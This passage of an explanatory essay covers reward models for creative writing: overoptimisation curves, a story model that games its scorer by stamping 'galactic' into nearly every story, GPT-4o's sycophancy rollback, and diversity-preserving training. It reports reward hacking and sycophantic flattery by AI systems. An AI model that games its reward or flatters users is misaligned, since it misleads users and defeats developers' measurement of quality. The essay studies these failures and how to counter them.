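The reward therefore depends on the judgement of whoever chose the reference. If the plain ending were the reference, a clumsy summary in which the woman locks up, posts the key and catches a bus might predict it better than the ornate ending would. The reward measures how well a draft helps to predict one particular text, so it measures quality only if good drafts help to predict good texts.

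The researchers support this assumption by comparing the reward's rankings with GPT-4o's on writing requests. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, which is moderate agreement with another model rather than with people. Model judges also selected the writing requests for training and scored the finished systems, so the project still uses judges before and after training, though not during it.

OPERA's reward added only modest gains to those from fine-tuning. Before using the reward, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 20,000 examples of reasoning, which raised its score on a creative-writing benchmark from 65.25 to 71.92. Training with the reward then raised the score only to 72.89, a difference smaller than the reported spread in the scores. The gain on WritingBench was clearer, from 76.63 to 78.19. A rubric reward did slightly worse than OPERA on both benchmarks.

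Perplexity may have been more useful for building the 20,000 examples, where it selected the next reasoning step. Predictability is a more sensible goal for a chain of reasoning than for a poem. After fine-tuning, the creative-writing score was 71.92 when perplexity selected the steps and 65.79 when a model judge did.

### Keeping different failures apart

All these methods give each draft a single number as its reward. A haiku could score 0.63 because it has the wrong number of syllables or because it lacks surprise, and the training algorithm receives the same number either way. Jin and colleagues argue that such totals waste information because they can hide how serious a failure is and don't show which part of the output caused it.

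In the test case, a model writes code for small web applications such as games and calculators. An application gets a reward of 0 if it is in the wrong format or its code is invalid, and 0.1 if the code is valid but would fail to run. If it would run, the reward is between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many requirements it misses and how important they are. A language model makes these assessments mostly by reading the code, so it may misjudge how an application behaves.

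The system also traces each missed requirement to the code that probably caused it. If a draft scores below its group's average, training lowers the probability of the faulty code three times as strongly as that of unrelated code. If the draft scores above average, training raises the probability of the faulty code by the normal amount and that of the rest slightly more strongly. The table shows the share of applications that passed a benchmark called MiniAppBench.

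| Feedback in training | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, no reward | 26.85% |
| 1 if every requirement is met, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Graded reward | 33.00% |
| Graded reward and located faults | 41.25% |
| The same, but always pushing faulty code down | 37.00% |

The all-or-nothing reward barely helped, because it treated an application with one missing button the same as one that wouldn't start. Locating the faults helped even more than grading them. Penalizing faulty code in every draft did less well, perhaps because it discouraged drafts that were better than the alternatives despite their faults.

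This is the best evidence here for keeping failures separate, though the system still gives each draft a single reward and uses the located faults only to decide where in the draft to apply it. The evidence also comes from code, where a broken button can usually be traced to a particular line. Ruth could mark the simile about the old dog, and training could make those words less likely without penalizing the rest of the ornate ending. But Dev complains that the plain ending merely stops, and he has no words to mark because he is objecting to something the writer left out.

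## What happens when a model is pushed to maximise a taste score?

Training raises a reward whether or not the quality the developer wanted to measure rises with it. Goodhart's law describes this problem: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart set out the idea in 1975, writing about British monetary policy. The law implies that a scorer good enough to rank existing stories can still be a poor target for a model that writes new ones.

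### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose a reward model makes random errors that vary as much as the quality of the endings it scores. A language model writes ten endings and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the winner's quality is 1.1 standard deviations above that of a typical ending, and the reward model overrates it by the same amount. With a thousand endings, both figures rise to 2.3. The errors cancel out across all the endings, but not among the winners, because an ending is more likely to win if the reward model overrates it.

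If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, and we measure each from its average, the expected quality of an ending with a given score is

$$\text{expected quality} = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

In the example, that is half the score. The scores become more inflated as they rise, but a higher score still means a better ending. With random error of this kind, optimisation improves the endings less than the scores suggest, but it does no harm.

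The harmful errors in a reward model are those that grow as the policy's writing becomes less like what the raters saw. Suppose that no ending in the preference data had more than two similes, and that endings with two usually beat endings with none. A reward model could learn that each simile adds a point, which is accurate enough for those endings. Training would then push the policy towards endings with nine similes, which the reward model would score higher than anything Ruth or Dev has read. Researchers call it reward overoptimisation when the score keeps rising after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

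### The curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Buying enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" score as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to a broad range of requests. The researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised answers against the smaller models.

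The researchers maximised the small reward model's score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that its answers score higher. With both methods, the small reward model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

To describe the curve, the researchers needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the policy. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

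$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\pi$ the optimised one. If a model starts by writing each of two endings half the time and finishes by writing the plain one 90 per cent of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the change in the gold score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

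The coefficient $\alpha$ reflects how much true quality rises as the policy moves, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly those gains shrink and turn into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to failures outside the range of the training data, such as a reward model always scoring longer answers higher. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, reinforcement learning raises the gold score by 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. The gain falls to zero when $d$ reaches 7.4, and beyond that the model scores lower than it did before training.

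The researchers chose these formulas to fit the data rather than deriving them from a theory. But they settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and reached higher peaks. More data also helped, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons brought very little improvement.

Some methods train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimise, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too. It used GPT-4's choices as the measure of quality.

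In both papers, however, a model's score stood in for true quality, so the curves show how one model's score departs from another's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that people's ratings can also differ from what they really want, which the curves don't measure.

### "Galactic"

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories. They rewarded it using a LitBench reward model trained on Reddit upvotes, and estimated true quality with a separate writing benchmark marked by a language model. The reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8.

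By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The word does not make a single story worse, and the reward model scores one story at a time, so it could not penalise the repetition. The habits also spread to the reasoning that the model wrote before each story, although the reward model never received it. The share of this reasoning that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1 to 59 per cent.

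Using a judge that compares drafts doesn't prevent overoptimisation either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge on Reddit votes and treated its verdicts as the gold standard. They used its labels on pairs of stories to train smaller judges, which then chose between new drafts from a story-writing model. In one run, the writer's rating under the gold judge, measured in Elo points as in chess, rose to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85 per cent of the time. After the same number of steps as the later version, a writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge was rated higher, at 542.

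The judge in that run reasoned before choosing. On a fixed set of story pairs, judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. But writers trained with the reasoning judges had lower peaks in seven of eight matched settings. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause.

They also compared successive versions of one judge. A version that judged 79.2 per cent of the pairs correctly trained a better writer than a later version that judged 82.3 per cent correctly. As in the tests by Jia and colleagues, a judge's accuracy on fixed pairs was a poor predictor of how useful it was in training.

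### The eyeball kick

Anyone who reads ten stories will notice "galactic", but other habits are harder to pin down. The blogger nostalgebraist's post "Hydrogen Jukeboxes" borrows the poet Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for a flashy phrase that impresses readers at first glance. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, quotes examples from DeepSeek's R1 and an experimental OpenAI model for writing fiction. In one, a woman's shadow "began unspooling from her feet". In another, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floor like amber. Many of these phrases pair something abstract with something physical. Others reuse images of echoes, whispers, heartbeats and rivers.

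Alexander turns this into a theory of bad taste. Bad art relies on easy effects that impress an untrained audience, but more experienced people tire of them because they are everywhere. He compares AI prose with a child's poster of rainbows and smiling animals, and with Kenyan school essays in which pupils used lists of "wow words" to impress the examiner. On this view, the dusk that waits "like an old dog" might be a good simile in a single story. Ruth may dislike it, and Dev may like it, because only she has marked hundreds of stories with a dusk like that.

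Anyone can check the examples by asking a model for fifty stories and counting the unspooling shadows. Alexander's explanation is harder to check. He thinks both models were "likely" trained on the ratings of people with little training, who rewarded whatever sounded literary, but he infers this from the prose and cites no records of how either company trained its model. The models could also have picked up the habit from the text they learned to predict, or from a language-model judge.

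*POLARIS* (2026), which describes a system for training small models to write long stories, provides some evidence that optimisation can cause ornate prose. A language-model judge scored the stories on a list of good qualities, and models optimised for those qualities produced "systematically purple prose". The researchers therefore added a criterion for overwrought language. Because the reward came from a language model, purple prose can arise even when no untrained readers score the stories, although the judge may have learned its preferences from such readers earlier.

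Alexander's explanation is still plausible, since lay readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment preferred GPT-4o's unassisted prose to that of trained writers. To test it, researchers would need to train one copy of a model on lay readers' choices and another on trained readers' choices, then count the eyeball kicks in each copy's writing before and after training.

### Which features do scorers overrate?

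The best-known bias is towards length. Gao and colleagues mention that optimised models at OpenAI wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones, and the writing models that Jia and colleagues trained on scores were long-winded too. Subtracting points for length doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When researchers corrected for length in methods that train directly on preferences, overoptimisation continued and may even have got worse. A model that can no longer gain from length can exploit other weaknesses in the score.

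*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists other biases that researchers have found in preference models, including biases towards concrete details, familiar knowledge and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It links such biases to the training data. If people chose the more flattering reply slightly more often than not, a reward model can learn to score flattery higher, and a model trained to maximise that score then flatters constantly.

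A language-model judge may also prefer writing that resembles its own, though the story-writing experiments offer only suggestive evidence of this. Raychev and colleagues used models from the Qwen3 family as writers, judges and gold judge. They suggest that as the writers' drafts became less like the Reddit stories, the judges may have relied on preferences they had before training. The gold judge would then have favoured writers whose stories matched the Qwen3 family's preferences. The researchers didn't test this, but they asked a different Qwen3 judge to compare some of the best stories. Writers trained with judges that answered immediately won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no advantage. The gold judge also missed repetition across stories. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from a writer's highest-rated version began with the same line.

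### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

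OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who is encouraged to quit their job can click thumbs-up long before they find out whether the advice was good.

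OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward, including thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well in it.

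This is OpenAI's own account, which the company called an early assessment, and it published no figures showing how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. OpenAI changed the mixture of rewards, whereas Gao and colleagues pushed a model further and further towards a single reward. But in both cases, a signal that was useful in moderation did damage once it had too much influence on training.

### How well do the remedies work?

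The most obvious remedy is better judges. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues and of Raychev and colleagues, larger judge models generally led to better results. Raychev and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter judge could improve on smaller ones even when the writing model had only 4 billion parameters. These results concern how closely one model can imitate another. Better human raters should help for a different reason, because their choices define what the reward model is trained to predict. But none of these experiments trained one writing model on experts' choices and another on lay readers' choices to see which model's writing stayed good for longer.

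Developers can also limit how far the policy moves, usually by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It kept the policy nearer the start of the curve but didn't raise the peak, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. A strict limit can prevent improvement. When Raychev and colleagues loosened their limit in steps, the writer's peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122.

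How much movement is safe depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for this. If the reward model learned from $M$ comparisons and $K$ is the limit on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

A limit well below $\log M$ gives up gains the reward model could provide, and one well above it risks overoptimisation. The rule also implies that extra data soon adds little. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, but the achievable gain grows with the square root of $\log M$, so it rises by only about 41 per cent. The rule fitted experiments with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons very well, though for the smallest reward model a formula without the square root fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues used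 a large reward model in place of people, and they selected or reweighted the outputs of a fixed model instead of training one, so a developer shouldn't treat the rule as an exact setting.

A third possibility is to retrain the reward model during the run on the new kinds of output the policy produces. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, dividing a run among $k$ successive reward models should add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. At the distance where the gold score would peak with a single reward model, using four would give about 2.4 times the gain. They derived this prediction from simplified assumptions and didn't test it.

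Baldo and colleagues tried something similar with a model that replies to patients as a counsellor. They collected about 15,000 pairs in which one reply showed a habit that the policy had exploited and the other didn't. They added these to the reward model's original 30,000 pairs, retrained it and used it to train a new policy. The new policy exploited mostly different habits, and its quality rose and fell as before. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also recommends adding training examples aimed at particular biases. This may well remove those biases, but Baldo and colleagues' result suggests that a policy will then exploit others. But they retrained the reward model only once, so retraining it repeatedly might work better.

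Their own method leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties as problems appear. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent outputs, looks for a habit that the reward model seems to encourage, and adds any it finds to a list. A judge then checks all new outputs for the listed habits, and each one it finds lowers the score by half a point. The table shows the results for stories.

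| Reward | Reward-model score, late in training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The writer with the lower reward did better on the benchmark, and its score fell much less after peaking. This is the most direct evidence for any of these remedies in fiction, though it comes from one training run of each kind and a benchmark scored by a model. The method also can't penalise a habit until the policy has begun to show it. *RLMR* claims that its penalty for breaking a request's requirements also prevented reward hacking, but a story can meet every requirement and still be full of stock images such as unspooling shadows.

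All these experiments used models to detect the decline. Human readers would be a better check if their choices never affected the reward, because the policy couldn't learn to exploit them. Both RLMR and Jia et al. had people judge the finished models, but a test at the end can't show whether an earlier version was better. A panel would have to read samples throughout training, several stories at a time, or it would miss "galactic" as the reward model did.

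It is encouraging that OpenAI's testers noticed something the measurements had missed, but this is one case, and we don't know how often such misgivings turn out to be wrong. The developer also has to use the panel sparingly. If the panel rates two hundred versions of a model and the developer releases the highest-rated one, the panel's score has become a target too, and the released version will probably be one that the panel overrates.

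## How can a reward make room for many good answers?

Even if a panel never overrated an ending, a model trained to maximise the panel's scores would write fewer kinds of ending than readers enjoy. If the plain ending scores 8.1 and the ornate one 8.0, every ornate ending lowers the average reward, so the policy with the highest average reward writes only plain ones. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that this happens even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly. Giving everyone the same answer does no harm when the request is a sum, but it makes a model of little use for writing wedding speeches.

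### How 60 per cent becomes 98 per cent

With the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, training maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}$$

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, imagine moving a little probability from the ornate ending $B$ to the plain ending $A$. The average reward rises in proportion to $r(A) - r(B)$, but the penalty rises too, and by more the further the policy has already moved. The gain and the cost balance when

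$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one. The same holds for every pair of outputs, so the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_0 \exp(r/\beta)$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formally.

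If 60 per cent of readers prefer plain endings, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the plain style a lead of ln(60/40), or 0.405. If the model starts by writing each style half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of a plain ending become exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, so plain endings make up about 98 per cent of the output. The table shows the majority style's share for other values of β, and for readers who split 51 to 49.

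| β | Readers split 60/40 | Readers split 51/49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the problem remains under two other measures of distance from the starting model, since a strategy with a large enough lead, relative to β, still gets nearly all the probability. These results describe the policy that training approaches, so the policy from a run that stops early will be less extreme.

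The starting model also matters. If two endings earn the same reward, the best policy keeps their relative probability the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. A model that starts out writing nine plain endings for every ornate one will keep that ratio, even if readers like both equally. An ending that the starting model would never write will still have zero probability, which is a good reason to broaden the starting model first. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) does this by training the model further on varied creative writing before using any reward.

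A developer can also change the training objective. Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for entropy, which is higher the more evenly a model spreads its probability. The best policy then matches the readers' 60 to 40 split, whatever probabilities the starting model gave the answers. They apply the bonus only among responses that resemble natural language, a sensible limit because most possible strings are gibberish. In tests on two small models, the method reduced the mismatch between the models' output and the reward model's preferences by 29 and 41 per cent.

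*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes making good outputs equally likely by raising the reward of those the starting model rarely writes. If the starting model writes one of two equally good endings nine times as often as the other, and β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, for the rarer ending makes the two equally likely after training. The developer has to decide which outputs are good enough for the bonus. Neither method corrects the reward itself, which may already favour conventional writing.

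### Raters prefer the typical

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for such a bias in ratings of chatbot responses. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request that raters had scored as equally correct. They measured how typical each response was by how probable a base model found it. Raters tended to call the more typical response more helpful. The researchers describe the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

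$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy raises each starting probability to the power of 1 + α/β, before rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose two equally good endings start with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7, and the probability of the more typical ending rises to about 94 per cent. The 0.57 comes from a different scale of ratings, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

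Psychologists' findings on familiarity, such as the mere exposure effect, make this bias plausible. But two equally correct responses can differ in quality. If the typical one is also clearer, some of the supposed bias is a sound preference. The raters were also judging helpfulness, and raters might value surprise more in a story.

### How alike is what models write?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models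 wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These figures make the responses seem more alike than they are. Jiang and colleagues used responses to unrelated requests as a baseline, which score only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer baseline of responses that answer the same request with different ideas. For example, one might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Such pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of the original tests. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, though some sameness remains beyond that.

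Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and neither paper includes human answers for comparison.

In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) compare stories by models with stories by people. They had a language model work out a prompt that could have led to each of 10,272 published short stories. Five models then wrote a story for every prompt, producing 51,336 AI stories. One of the five, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, answered 304 questions about each human and AI story, such as how often it jumps in time. The narrator explained the theme in 77 per cent of the AI stories and 52 per cent of the human ones. 
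Subplots were absent from 79 per cent of the AI stories and 57 per cent of the human ones.

The researchers ranked the stories by how far each was from its 25 nearest neighbours. On average, human stories were at the 71st percentile for rarity and AI stories at the 49th. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because five sixths of the collection is AI writing and each AI story has four others written from the same prompt. A fairer measure is a story's distance from the average of its own source, which was about a fifth greater for human stories than for a typical model's. But this measure still compares one model with many authors, whose stories had already been accepted by an editor. A single author's stories might be as alike as a single model's.

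None of this shows that rewards caused the sameness, since models also learn from much the same text. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research by Kirk and colleagues in which models trained on human preferences wrote less varied responses than models trained only to imitate examples. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some fine-tuned models are more varied than the human data they should match. The clearest evidence comes from testing one model before and after reward training, as researchers did when they tried to prevent the loss of variety.

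### Paying for difference as well as quality

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, reward answers that are both good and different from other answers to the same request. In their method, Darling, the policy writes eight answers to a request and a reward model scores the quality of each. A classifier trained on human judgements then identifies which answers mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, and its reward is its quality multiplied by its diversity.

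The table shows how this works for four endings. An ending's advantage is its reward minus the group's average.

| Ending | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She posts the key and catches the bus | 9 | 2/3 | 6.0 | +2.25 | +0.67 |
| She posts the key and drives away | 8 | 2/3 | 5.3 | +1.25 | 0 |
| She keeps the key | 7 | 1 | 7.0 | +0.25 | +1.67 |
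| A passing dog eats the key | 3 | 1 | 3.0 | −3.75 | −2.33 |

Under Darling, the ending in which she keeps the key gains the most, although it isn't the best of the four. The ending with the dog still loses, because multiplying by diversity can't make up for poor quality. If the quality and diversity rewards were added instead, a large enough diversity bonus could.

Li and colleagues compared Darling with two methods that favour rare but good answers. DivPO trains the model to prefer the most unusual of the high-quality answers to the least unusual answer. The unlikeliness method gives a higher reward to answers the model was unlikely to write. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

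| Training | Distinct answers per request | Distinct four-word sequences | Creative-writing rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.28 | 93.9% | 636 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% | 659 |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 94.1% | 639 |
| Unlikeliness | 3.53 | 93.2% | 724 |
| Darling | 5.49 | 96.0% | 905 |

Training on quality alone cut the number of distinct answers by more than half. Darling preserved the variety and had the highest creative-writing rating, perhaps because the model tried more kinds of answers during training. The same pattern held for a 70-billion-parameter model. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the creative writing on criteria that included originality and avoiding clichés, so the ratings partly measure what Darling rewards.

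In one of the researchers' own examples, though, some of the variety Darling adds makes the answers worse. A user wants the name of one shop that sells leather wallets and asks the model not to explain its reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times out of four. After training with Darling, it suggests Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it adds a long explanation each time. The researchers count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because their explanations differ, even though the user asked for no explanations.

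### Novelty search and a grid of poems

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley removed quality from the reward. In novelty search, which they set out fully in 2011, a program scores higher the more its behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours of other programs, including earlier ones kept in an archive. They used it to evolve controllers for a simulated robot in a maze, rewarding the robot for ending up somewhere new, and 39 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. When they instead rewarded the robot for ending near the exit, it got stuck in dead ends close to the exit, and only 3 of 40 runs succeeded.

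A maze's walls limit the number of new places, so a robot that keeps finding them eventually reaches the exit. Writing has no similar limit, so a program rewarded only for novelty could produce new nonsense forever and never write a good poem.

Quality-diversity methods score quality again, but each solution competes only with similar ones. The most widely used is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune published in 2015. *Large Language Models as In-context AI Generators for Quality-Diversity* (2024) describes its steps. The developer divides the possibilities into cells, each of which can hold one solution. The program picks a stored solution at random, alters it, scores the result and finds the cell it belongs to. It stores the new solution if the cell is empty or if the new solution scores higher than the one already there.

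Suppose the cells sort poems by tone and form, and the best poems so far have these scores:

| | Haiku | Sonnet | Limerick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mournful | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Comic | 4 | empty | 9 |

A new comic sonnet that scores 5 goes into the empty cell. A comic haiku that scores 6 replaces the one that scored 4. A mournful sonnet that scores 8 is better than both, but the program discards it because the cell for mournful sonnets already holds one that scored 9. A single ranking would have kept the mournful sonnet and left the archive without a comic sonnet.

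*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) built a grid like this for poems, by genre and tone. A language model rewrote stored poems, and GPT-4 sorted the results into cells and scored them. A version that told the model which genre and tone to aim for did about as well as requesting a good poem in a randomly chosen genre and tone each time. It did better with an older version of GPT-4. So when a developer can name the cells in advance and the model can write for them on request, the evolutionary search may add little.

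The grid also produces variety only along the axes the developer chose, so all six poems could still compare time to a river. The result is a collection of poems, so a developer who wants a model that writes this way still has to train one, perhaps on the archive.

### Is difference worth anything?

The nonsense poems and the wallet explanations show that an output can be different without being better. Variety can even make readers worse off. Suppose 60 per cent of readers like only plain endings, 40 per cent like only ornate ones, and the model doesn't know which kind of reader it is writing for. If it always writes a plain ending, it pleases 60 per cent of them. If it writes plain endings 60 per cent of the time and ornate ones 40 per cent, it pleases only 52 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A policy that varies its endings in proportion to readers' preferences would therefore do worse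 than one that ignores the minority, at least when each reader gets a single ending.

The result changes if each reader gets two endings and needs to like only one. The policy that writes plain endings 98 per cent of the time pleases about 61 per cent of readers. The 60/40 policy pleases 76 per cent, and a model that deliberately writes one ending of each kind pleases everyone. Variety helps most when readers can choose between answers and the model plans those answers together.

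A user can often get such a set by asking for it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues recommend asking for, say, five jokes with their probabilities, and report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers at once, without probabilities, worked about as well or better. The benefit may therefore come mostly from asking for a list.

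Sameness can also do harm that no single reader notices. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites, help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Each writer benefited, but an editor filling an anthology might not have. A reward that scores one story at a time can't account for this similarity. Darling does, but only within each group of eight answers, so it doesn't account for repetition across requests, such as the word "galactic" in almost every story.

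### Words, distances or readers?

Word overlap takes little computation to measure, but it easily misses ideas repeated in different words. When Li and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on quality alone, the number of distinct answers fell from 5.28 to 2.08, but the share of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9 to 92.8 per cent. In the 70-billion-parameter model, that share rose from 91.7 to 94.6 per cent while the number of distinct answers fell.

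Embeddings catch many paraphrases but don't separate ideas from topic and style. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images. One measure of how widely the embeddings spread rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Another language model then labelled the idea in each response, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of the responses that the model could classify did fall, from 48 to about 35 per cent. But under the most effective instructions the model couldn't classify around two fifths of the responses, so the count of ideas is uncertain too.

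*Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) warns that automatic measures may miss distinctions that human readers notice. A reader might also see no real difference between two wallet recommendations that a classifier separates. Readers should therefore have the final say on whether a model's answers differ in a way that matters. They need to see several answers together and say which seem really different and which they would keep.

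People's answers to the same requests would show how much variety to expect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from crowdworkers for three requests, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. A usable comparison would probably need supervised writers, or answers written before chatbots existed.
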